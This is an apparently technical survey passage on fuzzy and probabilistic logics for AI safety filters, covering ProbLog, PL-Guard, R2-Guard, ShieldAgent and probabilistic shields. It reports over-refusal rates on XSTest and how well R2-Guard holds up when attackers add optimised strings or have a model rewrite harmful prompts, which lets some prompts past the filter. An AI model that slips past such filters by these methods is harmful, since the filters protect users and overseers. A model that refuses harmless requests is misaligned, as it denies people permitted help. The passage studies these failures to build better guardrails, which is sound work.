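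With a cut-off of 0.4, the product would also block the reply above, but the choice of formula would still matter because the formulas rank replies differently. A reply with degrees 0.6 and 0.6 scores higher than one with 0.55 and 1 under Gödel (0.6 against 0.55), but lower under the product (0.36 against 0.55). A developer could ask people to rank some sample replies and pick the formula whose ranking is closest to theirs.

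"If … then" also has several versions. Let a be the degree of "the subject is dangerous" and c the degree of "the warning is prominent". Under Łukasiewicz, "if the subject is dangerous, then the warning is prominent" has degree min(1, 1 − a + c), so with a = 0.7 and c = 0.6 the rule is 0.9 true. The corresponding Gödel version gives 0.6, and the product version gives c/a, about 0.86. All three make the rule fully true exactly when the warning is at least as prominent as the subject is dangerous (c ≥ a). In their comment on Elkan's article, Dubois, Prade and Smets call rules of this kind gradual, with the example "the taller you are, the heavier you are". Gradual rules improve on rules limited to true and false, which can only require a prominent warning above some fixed level of danger.

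### What each definition costs

The table shows what happens to three classical laws when A has degree 0.6:

| Statement | Classical logic | Gödel | Product | Łukasiewicz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or not A | 1 | 0.6 | 0.76 | 1 |
| A and not A | 0 | 0.4 | 0.24 | 0 |
| A and A | same as A | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.2 |

The Gödel definition breaks the first two laws, the Łukasiewicz definition breaks the third, and the product definition breaks all three. No definition can satisfy all three at every degree, because the argument that makes degrees of belief collapse would then apply to degrees of truth too.

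Losing "A or not A" matters when a developer splits a policy into cases. Suppose one rule requires a log entry for detailed replies and another requires one for replies that are not detailed. Together, the rules should require an entry for every reply. Under Gödel logic, though, a reply that is detailed to degree 0.5 requires an entry only to degree 0.5.

If "A and A" is no longer equivalent to "A", the verdict depends on how many times a rule mentions the same thing. Suppose a rule's only condition is "the instructions are detailed", and a reply meets it to degree 0.7. If the developer adds "the instructions are specific", which means nearly the same thing and is also met to degree 0.7, the Łukasiewicz value of the two conditions together is only 0.4, and the filter stops blocking the reply.

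Graded truth also makes programs harder to verify. In *Generalising KAT to verify weighted computations* (2019), Gomes, Madeira and Barbosa extend most of the standard rules for proving programs correct to programs whose tests have graded results, but the rule for loops fails in general. They recover it by requiring that "A and A" always equal A, which is true of Gödel's minimum but not of the other two.

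Gödel's "and" has a different drawback. Its value depends only on the condition with the lowest degree, so a reply with degrees 0.6 and 0.7 gets the same value as one with 0.6 and 1, although the second reply concerns a far more dangerous subject.

Łukasiewicz has the opposite problem, because it adds up the amounts by which the conditions fall short of 1. Suppose a filter allows an agent's plan only if all twenty of its steps are cautious, and each step is cautious to degree 0.95. The twenty shortfalls of 0.05 add up to 1, so the conjunction is 0 and the filter blocks the plan at any cut-off above 0. The product gives about 0.36 and the minimum gives 0.95. A plan made up entirely of very cautious steps surely isn't completely incautious, so Łukasiewicz is a poor choice for long lists of conditions.

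### Margins in signal temporal logic

For a physical rule, the degree can be a distance or a speed instead of a number between 0 and 1. Signal temporal logic (STL) extends linear temporal logic to quantities that vary continuously. Its basic statements have the form f(x) > 0, and its operators can have time limits, so □[2,3] (v > 5) means that the speed v stays above 5 between two and three seconds from now.

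STL has an ordinary true-or-false semantics and a quantitative one, called robust semantics. Reimann, Bray and colleagues (2024), in *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios*, explain that in the latter a positive value means true, a negative value means false, and the size of the value is the margin. The usual definition works from the inside of a formula outwards:

- f(x) > 0 has the value f(x).
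- "Not" changes the sign.
- "And" takes the smaller value, and "or" the larger.
- "Always" takes the smallest value in its time interval, and "eventually" the largest.

A German rule of thumb gives the safe gap to the car in front, in metres, as half the speed in kilometres per hour. In STL this is □( gap − speed/2 > 0 ). Over a short trace, the values are:

| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
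| Speed (km/h) | 100 | 100 | 96 | 90 | 84 |
| Gap (m) | 60 | 52 | 45 | 46 | 48 |
| Gap minus half the speed | 10 | 2 | −3 | 1 | 6 |
| Largest value from now to two seconds later | 10 | 2 | 6 | | |

The smallest value in the fourth row is −3, so the car breaks the rule by 3 metres. A looser rule, □[0,2] ◇[0,2]( gap − speed/2 > 0 ), allows the car to come too close if it restores the gap within two seconds. The smallest value in the last row is 2, so the car satisfies this rule by 2 metres.

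The margin shows how much measurement error the result can tolerate, because taking the smallest or largest of several numbers never magnifies an error in them. If the speeds are right and every gap is accurate to within less than 2 metres, the forgiving rule holds. A true-or-false verdict doesn't show this. But the margin is only this easy to interpret when all the conditions use the same unit. If a rule limits both the gap and the speed, "and" compares metres with kilometres per hour, and changing the units can change the margin, though never its sign.

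Reimann and colleagues found a further difficulty with "and" when they formalised driving scenarios from ISO 34502, an international standard for testing automated vehicles. Part of their definition of danger is that another car is ahead, but not far enough ahead. If s is the distance in metres by which it is ahead and the limit is 50, this is s ≥ 0 ∧ s ≤ 50, and its value is the smaller of s and 50 − s:

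| Distance ahead, s | Value of s ≥ 0 | Value of s ≤ 50 | Value of the conjunction | Value after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 10 | 10 | 0.005 |
| 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 10 | 40 | 10 | 0.08 |

The degree of danger peaks halfway and then falls as the cars get closer, when it should keep rising, so a car 10 metres ahead counts as no more dangerous than one 40 metres ahead. Reimann and colleagues suggest rewriting the conditions with reciprocals, as 1/s ≥ 0 ∧ 1/s ≥ 1/50. This is true in exactly the same cases, and its value rises steadily as s falls. However, the value is no longer a distance, so nobody can compare it directly with a sensor's error. The problem did not affect their main experiment on recordings of German motorways, which only counted how often the formulas were true.

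Margins are less useful for text than for sensor readings. A developer can write "the harm score always stays below 0.5" in STL, and a conversation whose highest score is 0.3 then satisfies the rule by 0.2. But unlike a distance sensor, a classifier doesn't come with a known maximum error, so a paraphrase could move its score by much more than 0.2.

### Training a network towards a rule

A filter uses degrees of truth to reach a verdict, and developers can also use them to train the network that supplies the facts. A differentiable logic turns a rule into a formula whose value changes smoothly, or nearly so, with the network's outputs. The training program calculates how much the rule's value would change if each output rose slightly (the gradient), then adjusts the network to make the rule truer, which requires no labels.

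Van Krieken and colleagues use the example rule that every part of a chair is a cushion or an armrest. Given a picture, a network assigns confidence 0.9 to one object being a chair and 0.95 to a second object being part of it. For the second object, it gives "cushion" 0.5 and "armrest" 0.1. With product connectives, the rule has degree 0.61. Its gradient is 0.77 with respect to the "cushion" score and 0.43 with respect to the "armrest" score, so training mainly raises the network's confidence that the object is a cushion, which is a sensible guess.

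The result depends heavily on the connectives. Suppose a training example should satisfy two conditions, and the network gives them the degrees in the table. Each entry shows the gradient for the first condition and then for the second:

| "And" | Degrees 0.6 and 0.7 | Degrees 0.3 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gödel | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Product | 0.7 and 0.6 | 0.4 and 0.3 |
| Łukasiewicz | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |

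Gödel's "and" trains only the weakest condition. The product's gradient is small when both conditions are far from true, which is when the network has most to learn. Łukasiewicz's "and" gives no gradient unless the degrees add up to more than n − 1, where n is the number of conditions. Van Krieken and colleagues prove that the sum is that large for only 1/n! of all possible inputs, which is half of them for two conditions and about one in 3.6 million for ten.

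Taking the logarithm of the product solves its problem, because the gradient for a condition with degree x becomes 1/x, which is largest for the least true conditions. DL2, a logic designed for machine learning, replaces degrees of truth with a measure of how far a condition is from being true, where 0 means satisfied (*A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory*, 2026). "And" adds these distances and "or" multiplies them. If two conditions miss by 3 and 5, their conjunction misses by 8, and reducing either distance lowers the total.

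A network can repair a broken "if A then B" by raising B or by lowering A. Van Krieken and colleagues use the rule that ravens are black. If the network reports a raven that isn't black, it is more likely to be wrong about the raven than about the color, since most things that aren't black aren't ravens. The Gödel implication never lowers A to correct this, because its gradient for A is always 0. The Łukasiewicz implication raises B and lowers A equally.

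Experiments mostly support these criticisms. *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data* (2017) reports that the product consistently beat the other two on 20 symbolic problems. *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* (2026) reports that fuzzy logics consistently did worse than logics in which, roughly, improving any one condition always improves the conjunction. It adds that the range of numbers each logic uses may explain part of the difference. However, the system in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) still combines a rule's conditions in a way that amounts to the Łukasiewicz "and".

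Van Krieken and colleagues got their best results from mixtures of connectives that no longer satisfy the usual logical laws. That is fine for training, where the rule only has to push the network in a useful direction, but it would be a problem in a rule layer, where people need to know what the rule means. A network that satisfies a rule on its training examples can also break it on a new message, so a filter would still have to check the rule when the system runs.

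### Borderline cases

Some logicians accept that "the reply is detailed" can be neither plainly true nor plainly false, but doubt that it has a degree of truth as exact as 0.6. The simplest alternative uses Kleene's third value for borderline cases instead of unknown ones, but his tables then make "A or not A" borderline whenever A is.

Supervaluation, which the philosopher Kit Fine developed as a theory of vagueness, keeps "A or not A" true. A statement is true if it is true under every reasonable way of giving its vague words sharp boundaries, false if it is false under all of them, and borderline otherwise. Suppose the minimum for "detailed" instructions could reasonably be set at three, four, five or six steps. A reply with four steps is then borderline, because it counts as detailed under the first two boundaries but not under the other two. Under each boundary, though, the reply is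 either detailed or not, so "the reply is detailed or not detailed" is true.

Supervaluation also handles comparisons correctly. If a second reply has five steps and is also borderline, the statement "The four-step reply is detailed and the five-step reply is not" is false under every boundary, as it should be. Kleene's tables make the statement borderline because both halves are borderline. If each reply's degree of truth is the share of boundaries under which it is detailed, the four-step reply gets 0.5 and the five-step reply gets 0.75, and Gödel's "and" makes the statement 0.25 true.

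Supervaluation is not truth-functional. When A is borderline, so is "not A", yet "A or A" is borderline while "A or not A" is true, and no truth table for "or" can produce both results. The three-valued verdict on an unfinished trace is also not truth-functional, for a similar reason, with possible continuations in place of boundaries. Oddly, supervaluation also makes "There is a number of steps at which instructions become detailed" true under every boundary, although no particular number makes it true.

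A natural policy for a filter that uses supervaluation is to block what the rule forbids under every boundary, allow what it forbids under none, and escalate the rest to a person. The developer must still decide which boundaries are reasonable, which is itself a vague question. The number of combinations to check also grows quickly. Ten vague words with four boundaries each give 4¹⁰, or about a million, in the worst case.

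### Elkan's argument that fuzzy logic collapses

Elkan's proof that fuzzy logic collapses concerns the version with min, max and 1 − a. The classical equivalence it adds is between two ways of writing "if A then B":

¬(A ∧ ¬B) and B ∨ (¬A ∧ ¬B)

The first has degree max(1 − a, b) and the second max(b, min(1 − a, 1 − b)). If a = 0.2 and b = 0.4, these degrees are 0.8 and 0.6. So if equivalent formulas must have the same degree, no two statements can have degrees 0.2 and 0.4. Elkan repeats the argument for seven similar implications between A, B and their negations. This rules out every pair of degrees except those that are equal or add up to 1. Since a plainly true statement has degree 1, every other statement must then have degree 1 or 0.

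The arithmetic is right, but the equivalence depends on "B or not B" being fully true, so Dubois, Prade and Smets reject it for graded statements. Elkan anticipates this reply and grants that the collapse does not occur if we accept only the equivalences that min, max and 1 − a satisfy, but he objects that these allow very little reasoning.

Dubois, Prade and Smets answer Elkan with a result that R. C. T. Lee published in 1972. It concerns resolution, which many automated provers rely on to get from "A or B" and "not A or C" to "B or C". If the two starting statements have degrees above 0.5, the conclusion's degree lies between theirs. For example, if their degrees are 0.7 and 0.8, a program can conclude "B or C" to a degree between 0.7 and 0.8. This shows that fuzzy logic supports chains of reasoning, so Elkan's theorem does not make it useless.

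The theorem does matter for filters, because classically equivalent formulas can lead to different decisions. Suppose a filter allows a message if "if A then B" has a degree of at least 0.7. With the degrees above, it would allow the message under the first formula and block it under the second. A solver that checks two translations of a policy for classical equivalence would approve either one, and a program that simplifies formulas might swap them, though these steps are safe only when every statement is either true or false.

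Elkan also searched databases of more than 1.3 million papers published since 1988 and found no deployed expert system that relied mainly on fuzzy logic to reason about uncertainty. The successful uses of fuzzy logic were controllers, for example in camcorders and car transmissions. These typically had fewer than 100 rules and did not use one rule's conclusion as another's condition. He concluded that they worked because engineers could tune a few numbers in a small set of rules, and that other numerical rules would have worked as well.

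His critics disputed this too. Dubois, Prade and Smets named several expert systems that used fuzzy rules, including Cadiag-2 for medical diagnosis. Hamid Berenji, a NASA researcher, replied that fuzzy controllers need few rules because each fuzzy condition covers a wide range of situations. Serchuk later rejected the distinction between controllers and expert systems on which Elkan's claim rests. *On Elkan's theorems* (Bělohlávek and Klir, 2007) clarifies the mathematics with simpler proofs. Finding out whether graded rules would work well in a safety filter would still require tests on messages.

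### Graded rules in content filters

No one appears to have published a test of a content filter that combines graded facts with connectives like these. According to *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025), services such as OpenAI's Moderation API, Azure Content Safety and Amazon Bedrock Guardrails compute a risk score for a model's output and compare it with a preset threshold. The connective "and" combines at least two values, so it has no use in a check based on a single score.

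The nearest system is probably the one in *NASP-T* (2025), which classifies aviation safety reports and blocks nothing. It uses graded rules as a penalty in training. For the rule "if there was an engine failure, there was an emergency landing", the penalty comes from the Łukasiewicz implication and equals max(0, a − b), where a and b are the network's scores for the engine failure and the emergency landing. Scores of 0.7 and 0.4 would give a penalty of 0.3, which the training program multiplies by a weight for the rule's reliability, 0.85 for this rule.

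The scores in this system are probabilities, not degrees of truth. The penalty still makes sense, because if B is true whenever A is, A cannot be more probable than B. Most fuzzy formulas are harder to apply to probabilities, so a graded content filter would need scores that measure degree, such as the severity scores that Google's filters produce.

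## How can probabilities be carried through the rules?

Facts that are definite but unknown, such as whether a message contains a password, need probabilities rather than degrees of truth. A probabilistic logic assigns a probability to each complete combination of facts.

### Possible worlds

Each such combination is a possible world. It assigns true or false to every uncertain fact, so the ordinary truth tables apply within it. Each world has a weight, the probability that it is the actual one, and the weights add up to 1. The probability of a conclusion is the total weight of the worlds in which it holds.

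Suppose a company forbids its assistant to send personal data or login credentials to anyone outside the company. For one email, the labellers give a probability of 0.6 to "contains personal data", 0.3 to "contains credentials" and 0.7 to "the recipient is outside the company". If the three facts are independent, a world's weight is the product of one number for each fact. That number is the fact's probability if the fact is true in that world, and 1 minus its probability if it is false.

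| Personal data | Credentials | Outside recipient | Weight | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | 0.126 | yes |
| true | false | true | 0.294 | yes |
| false | true | true | 0.084 | yes |
| false | false | true | 0.196 | no |
| true | true | false | 0.054 | no |
| true | false | false | 0.126 | no |
| false | true | false | 0.036 | no |
| false | false | false | 0.084 | no |

The probability of a violation is the sum of the first three weights, 0.504. This approach keeps all the classical laws that fuzzy logics lose. For example, "the email contains personal data or it doesn't" is true in every world, so its probability is 1.

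Calculating each rule separately and treating the violations as independent saves work, but it overestimates the probability that at least one rule is broken. Both rules depend on the same recipient, and this method counts that uncertainty twice. The personal-data rule is broken with probability 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, and the credentials rule with probability 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, so the method gives 1 − 0.58 × 0.79, or about 0.542. That would be correct for two emails to two different people, either of whom might be outside the company. With one email, if the personal-data rule is not broken, the recipient is more likely to be a colleague, which lowers the probability that the credentials rule is broken from 0.21 to about 0.145.

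### Writing the calculation in ProbLog

ProbLog is a programming language that combines logical rules with probabilistic facts. The company's policy and the facts about this email look like this:

```
0.6::personal.
0.3::credentials.
0.7::outside.

violation :- personal, outside.
violation :- credentials, outside.

query(violation).
```

The symbol ":-" means "if", and a comma means "and". Two rules with the same conclusion work as an "or". *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (Yang, Marra and colleagues, 2023) defines the probability of a query as the sum over possible worlds described above, so this program returns 0.504.

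ProbLog can also take evidence into account. If a directory lookup shows that the recipient is outside the company, the program discards the worlds in which the recipient is a colleague and rescales the probabilities of the rest. The probability of a violation becomes 0.504/0.7 = 0.72.

The basic facts in a ProbLog program are independent, but conclusions drawn from them don't have to be. Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires (2025), in *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, trace this design back to Laplace and describe it as combining independent random choices with deterministic rules. Take the hospital whose filter blocks messages that both describe a condition and identify a patient, where each proposition has probability 0.6. Many such messages might be clinical letters, which do both:

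```
0.5::letter.
0.2::other_condition.
0.2::other_name.

condition :- letter.
condition :- other_condition.
patient :- letter.
patient :- other_name.
```

Here "condition" and "patient" each still have probability 0.6, but the probability that both are true is 0.52, compared with 0.36 if they were independent. ProbLog has a separate construction for mutually exclusive facts, which makes at most one of several alternatives true. The language can express dependence as long as somebody knows what it is, but a labeller that only detects whether a message describes a condition and whether it identifies a patient doesn't supply the probability that the message is a clinical letter.

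### PL-Guard

Chatterji, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PL-Guard*, use ProbLog to filter a chatbot's replies. The chatbot first drafts a reply. For each proposition in the policy, a language model then receives the user's request, the draft and a description of the proposition, and must answer "True" or "False". PL-Guard reads the probabilities that the model gives to these two words as its next output and ignores all others:

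p = P(True) / ( P(True) + P(False) )

If the model gives "True" 0.45, "False" 0.15 and everything else 0.40, the proposition gets a probability of 0.45/0.60 = 0.75.

The main version of the policy has 16 propositions. Eight rules define unsafe compliance, which means giving harmful help, and five define over-refusal, which means refusing a harmless request. Every rule joins one proposition about the request with one about the reply. For instance, one rule is broken if the request seeks help with hacking and the reply gives steps. ProbLog calculates a probability for each rule, and PL-Guard then chooses an action:

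- If any unsafe-compliance rule has a probability above 0.5, refuse or rewrite the reply.
- Otherwise, if any over-refusal rule has a probability above 0.5, answer the request helpfully.
- Otherwise, keep the draft.

The chatbot's prompt for the final reply includes this recommendation and the rule probabilities. The chatbot may not follow the recommendation, so PL-Guard can diagnose a bad draft correctly and still release a bad reply.

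In one example, a user asks how to blow up a balloon and the chatbot refuses. PL-Guard assigns a probability of 0.867 to "the reply refuses" and 0.621 to "the context is benign". Their product is about 0.54, so PL-Guard recommends answering.

The researchers tested PL-Guard on XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts designed to reveal exaggerated caution. All the methods used the same 14-billion-parameter Phi-3 model, which is now old, and a different language model graded the final replies:

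| Method | Unsafe compliance | Over-refusal | Seconds per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 22.0% | 2.0% | 12.3 |
| Policy in the prompt | 0.0% | 33.2% | 14.8 |
| Model judge | 6.0% | 5.2% | 33.4 |
| PL-Guard | 0.5% | 14.4% | 30.4 |

PL-Guard prevented 11 more unsafe replies than the model judge but refused 23 more safe requests. Which is better depends on how much worse it is to help with a harmful request than to refuse a harmless one. PL-Guard's threshold is adjustable, so testing it at several settings would have given a fairer comparison. The over-refusal rate also depends on the grader, and was 34.0% when measured by a simple text search for refusal phrases.

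A more detailed policy helped slightly. With only four propositions, unsafe compliance was 2.0% and over-refusal 16.4%. Going from 16 to 24 propositions changed neither rate. These differences are small, since 2.0% of the unsafe prompts is four replies and 0.5% is one. The researchers wrote all the policies by hand with help from GPT-5.5, so the experiment did not test automatic translation.

### Why PL-Guard acts on the strongest rule

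ProbLog can also calculate the total probability that a reply breaks at least one unsafe-compliance rule. Chatterji and colleagues don't compare this total with the threshold because a more detailed policy has more rules, and many weak suspicions can produce a high total even if no single rule has much support. For example, if eight independent rules each have probability 0.1, the total is about 0.57, and the filter would intervene.

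Intervening would be right if the probabilities were accurate and the rules were independent, as it was for the reply that scored 0.4 in each of ten categories of harm. But PL-Guard's rules overlap. A request for help with a weapon is usually also a request for help with wrongdoing, so the same uncertainty about the request can affect several rules. If the reply certainly gives steps and each description of the request has probability 0.4, assuming independence gives a total of 0.64, but the total should be 0.4 if the two descriptions always apply together. Small scores that are slightly too high would also inflate the total.

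The strongest rule's probability can never exceed the correct total, so acting on that probability avoids this inflation. However, the filter can then miss a reply that is suspicious in many small ways. Modeling how the rules overlap and then using the total would be better.

Acting on the strongest rule also makes it less clear what the probabilities contribute to PL-Guard's results. Each rule joins two independent facts, so its probability is the product of theirs and can exceed 0.5 only if both of theirs do. A filter that rounded every fact to true or false at 0.5 would therefore trigger every unsafe-compliance rule that PL-Guard triggers. It would also trigger some that PL-Guard doesn't, such as a rule whose facts have probabilities 0.6 and 0.7. The low rate of unsafe compliance probably comes from asking several narrow questions about each reply. Carrying the probabilities through the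 rules may have reduced over-refusal, but we can't confirm this because none of the four methods tested was a version of PL-Guard with rounded facts.

### Weighted rules

In ProbLog the facts are uncertain, but the rules always hold. *R2-Guard* (Kang and Li, 2024), an older design, makes the rules uncertain too. It starts with existing classifiers that score a prompt for categories such as "self-harm" and for "unsafe" in general. It then connects the categories with rules such as "if self-harm instructions, then self-harm" and "if self-harm, then unsafe", each with a numerical weight.

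Together, the rules and weights form a Markov logic network, which turns a set of weighted formulas into probabilities for possible worlds. The weight of a world is its weight according to the classifiers, multiplied by e^w for every rule of weight w that the world satisfies. Suppose the classifiers give "self-harm" 0.8 and "unsafe" 0.5, and the only rule is "if self-harm, then unsafe". Its weight is about 1.39, so satisfying it multiplies a world's weight by 4:

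| Self-harm | Unsafe | Weight from the classifiers | Satisfies the rule | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0.4 | yes | 1.6 |
| true | false | 0.4 | no | 0.4 |
| false | true | 0.1 | yes | 0.4 |
| false | false | 0.1 | yes | 0.4 |

The new weights add up to 2.8, and the worlds where the prompt is unsafe account for 2.0 of this, so the probability of "unsafe" rises from 0.5 to about 0.71. A hard rule, which allows no exceptions, would delete the second row and raise the probability to 0.83. The rule also works from conclusion to condition: because the prompt might be safe, the probability of "self-harm" falls from 0.8 to about 0.71. A ProbLog rule only derives new conclusions, so it would leave this probability at 0.8.

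Weighted rules tolerate mistakes in the policy better than hard rules do. If two hard rules contradict each other in every world, no worlds are left and the filter can't calculate anything. With weighted rules, the filter still gets an answer, which favours the rule with more weight. However, a weighted rule never makes a violation impossible, and enough contrary evidence can outweigh it. That is reasonable for a generalisation like "self-harm content is unsafe", but not for the payment assistant's $1,000 cap.

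R2-Guard's rules seem to help. Kang and Li compared it with an ensemble that used the same classifiers and took the highest score. Across six sets of prompts, R2-Guard averaged 0.869, the ensemble 0.816 and the best single classifier 0.776, on a scale where 1 means perfect separation of safe and unsafe prompts. On the two sets where Kang and Li compared methods of learning the rules' weights, training on randomly generated scores worked about as well as training on real examples.

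R2-Guard also detected at least 94% of harmful prompts under attacks that add optimised strings or evolve disguised wording, but only 58% and about 37% under two attacks in which a language model rewrites the prompt. Some of the rewritten prompts were less harmful than the originals, so these misses are harder to interpret. The test used only harmful prompts, so some of R2-Guard's advantage over other classifiers may come from flagging prompts more readily in general.

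### ShieldAgent

*ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) applies weighted rules to agents that use websites. GPT-4o extracts the rules from policy documents and translates them into linear temporal logic. When the agent proposes an action, ShieldAgent uses searches, classifiers and other tools to decide whether each relevant proposition is true or false. It therefore discards uncertainty about the facts and keeps it only in the rules.

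ShieldAgent compares two worlds that differ only in whether the agent takes the action. It allows the action if the probability of the first world minus that of the second is at or above a cut-off. Suppose the relevant rules are all prohibitions and the cut-off is −0.5. An action that breaks one rule of weight 0.4 gets a difference of about −0.20, so ShieldAgent allows it. Breaking three such rules gives −0.54, and breaking one rule of weight 3 gives −0.91, so ShieldAgent blocks both actions. This lets a company tolerate minor violations, but the filter is therefore not sound for its low-weight rules, even if every fact is correct.

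Chen and colleagues argue that treating every rule as absolute would cause too many false alarms, since some extracted rules are inaccurate or unimportant. One of the methods they compared comes close to testing this. It asks GPT-4o about each rule in turn and flags the agent's behaviour if any answer is "violated":

| Method | Accuracy, two kinds of attack | False-block rate, two kinds of attack |
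|---|---|---|
| Flag if any rule is violated | 82.0% and 81.6% | 18.1% and 15.0% |
| ShieldAgent | 90.4% and 91.7% | 5.6% and 4.0% |

The two methods also check facts differently, so the weights may not explain the whole difference in their results. In a separate test, ShieldAgent gave feedback to an agent while the agent worked on six websites. Among the tasks that the agent completed, the share that followed the policy rose from 22.8% to 50.7% on the worst site and from 67.9% to 80.5% on the best. The improvement was large, but about a fifth to a half of the completed tasks still broke the policy, depending on the site.

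### Probabilistic logic shields

A filter that has calculated the probability of a violation can do something other than allow or block. Yang and colleagues designed a shield for controllers that choose between actions at random, with probabilities that depend on the situation. Their shield adjusts these probabilities:

π⁺(a | s) = π(a | s) × P(safe | s, a) / P_π(safe | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the controller chooses action a in state s, and P(safe | s, a) is the probability, calculated in ProbLog, that this action is safe. The denominator is the average safety of the controller's choices, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

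In one of their examples, a car has an obstacle in front of it with probability 0.8, and accelerating towards an obstacle causes a crash with probability 0.9. Accelerating is therefore safe with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28. If braking is always safe and the controller chooses each action with probability 0.5, the overall probability of being safe is 0.64. The shield lowers the probability of accelerating to 0.5 × 0.28/0.64, or about 0.22, which raises the overall probability of being safe to about 0.84.

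Under the ProbLog model, the adjusted controller is always at least as safe as the original, because the formula shifts probability towards actions that are safer than average. This guarantee is much weaker than an ordinary shield's. The car still accelerates 22% of the time, although accelerating will probably cause a crash. The probabilistic shield rules out an action only if that action has no chance of being safe. Its main advantage is in training. Its output changes smoothly with the probabilities, so the controller can learn from the safety of every available action, not just the one it takes.

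Yang and colleagues tested the method in two simple games and a car-racing simulation. With noisy sensors, their controllers had 24.5% fewer violations during training than controllers with a shield that rounded each sensor reading to 0 or 1. They conclude that rounding harms safety even when sensors are over 99% accurate. But the advantage was 25.7% with perfect sensors, where there was nothing to round. Most of the advantage therefore probably came from the better training method, which weakens the evidence for their conclusion.

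The shield looks only one or a few steps ahead. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) extends it to longer actions, such as driving to the next intersection. The paper defines the safety of a longer action as the expected product of the safety probabilities of its steps, and applies the same formula to the controller's choice between longer actions. If ten steps are each safe with probability 0.99, the whole action is safe with probability about 0.90. A learned estimator predicts the safety of a longer action from experience, so the method doesn't need a full model of the environment.

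The extended method was compared with the original shield in a simulated city where the vehicle sometimes repeated its previous move by accident. It cut violations by 98% when the estimator was trained in advance and by 75% when it learned during the run. The tests used noise-free sensors and assumed the rules were correct, so they show that looking further ahead helps, but they don't test how well the method handles uncertain facts.

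Multiplying safety probabilities across steps also assumes that the steps' risks are independent. Suppose the only risk on a ten-step journey is a road closure, which has probability 0.1 and would make every step unsafe. The journey is safe with probability 0.9, but the product is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. The product counts one uncertain fact ten times, which is the same error as in the email example.

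### Are the facts independent?

The answer of 0.504 for the email also depends on assuming independence. Without that assumption, the three scores show only that the probability of a violation is between 0.3 and 0.7.

*On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2024) shows that some beliefs cannot be expressed with independent facts. In its example, a network classifies a traffic light whose red and green lights are never on together. The network should be able to assign a probability of 1 to exactly one light being on while leaving open which one it is. But if the two facts are independent, the probability that both lights are on is the product of their probabilities. That product is zero only if the network gives one of the lights a probability of zero, which means being certain that that light is off. A filter would have the same difficulty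 with a recipient who is either a patient or a member of staff, but not both. If it gives each a probability of 0.5 and treats them as independent, it assigns 0.25 to the recipient being both and 0.25 to the recipient being neither, although both cases are impossible.

Van Krieken and colleagues argue that this makes a network overconfident when it learns from a rule instead of labels, because training pushes it to pick one of the permitted answers without evidence. Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires dispute this, saying the bias appears because van Krieken and colleagues used only examples that satisfy the rule, while the original training method also uses examples that break it. They represented each light with an image of a handwritten 0 or 1, trained networks on both kinds of example, and did not observe the bias.

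Their experiment answers the claim about training better than the claim about what independent facts can express. A clear picture of a 0 or a 1 leaves little doubt about either light, so the networks did not need to represent uncertainty about which one was on. A filter often needs to represent this kind of uncertainty when it reads an ambiguous message. Both papers study how networks learn, and neither measures the errors that assuming independence causes in a finished filter.

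R2-Guard gives some indirect evidence that these errors matter in content filtering. It still multiplies its classifiers' scores, but its rules then correct for links between the categories, and this worked better than taking the highest score. The learned weights also tended to be larger for categories more strongly correlated in the data. PL-Guard has no such correction, even though one model answers all its questions about a text and probably repeats a misreading in several answers.

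### Are the scores calibrated?

Scores are calibrated if they match how often the facts are true. For example, 70% of the messages that score 0.7 for "contains personal data" should contain personal data. Possible-worlds reasoning assumes that scores are calibrated, so an inaccurate score leads to an inaccurate conclusion even if the rules are right.

Chatterji and colleagues acknowledge that PL-Guard's scores are not calibrated, but they did not measure the error. Dividing by the combined probability of the two permitted words, "True" and "False", adds to the problem because it hides how likely the model was to write either one. A model that gives "True" a probability of 0.64 and "False" 0.32 gets a score of 0.67. So does a model that gives them 0.02 and 0.01, even though it puts the remaining 0.97 on other words.

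Joining facts can magnify the error. If two independent facts each score 0.8 but are true only 65% of the time, the filter calculates 0.64 for their conjunction when it should be 0.42. Near the threshold, even a small error can change the decision. In the balloon example, lowering the score for "benign context" from 0.621 to 0.57 would bring the product below 0.5, and PL-Guard would keep the refusal.

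A different failure occurred when a user asked how to get another person's official record. XSTest labels this request unsafe, but PL-Guard gave "harmful request" a probability of only 0.060 and "harmful reply" 0.107. ProbLog correctly multiplied these to get 0.006, and the chatbot explained which government office to contact. Chatterji and colleagues point out that this answer was arguably safe, and suggest adding propositions about third-party records and authorisation. Such errors are easier to locate with intermediate scores than with a judge that gives only a verdict.

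Developers could adjust the scores against messages that people have labelled, as Chatterji and colleagues propose. This would make each fact's score more accurate on similar messages, but it would not make the facts independent, and an attacker could still look for wording that gets a misleadingly low score.

### How much does exact inference cost?

Forty uncertain facts produce about a trillion possible worlds. Yang and colleagues note that exact inference is #P-complete, meaning it is as hard as counting the ways to make a logical formula true. No known algorithm does this quickly in every case.

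A program can often calculate a probability without listing the worlds. For the email, it can calculate the probability of either kind of content as 1 − 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.72, then multiply by 0.7 to get 0.504. ProbLog looks for such shortcuts automatically and compiles the rules into a circuit, a reusable sequence of additions and multiplications. Evaluating a circuit takes time proportional to its size. Because its rules rarely change, a filter can compile the circuit once and insert new scores for each message.

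This works well if the circuit stays small, but looking ahead can make it grow very quickly. Yang and colleagues measured this in a version of Pac-Man in which the shield had to consider where ghosts might be:

| Steps ahead | Sensors | Circuit size | Seconds to evaluate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 116 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 12 | 1,073 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 24 | 8,246 | 0.66 |
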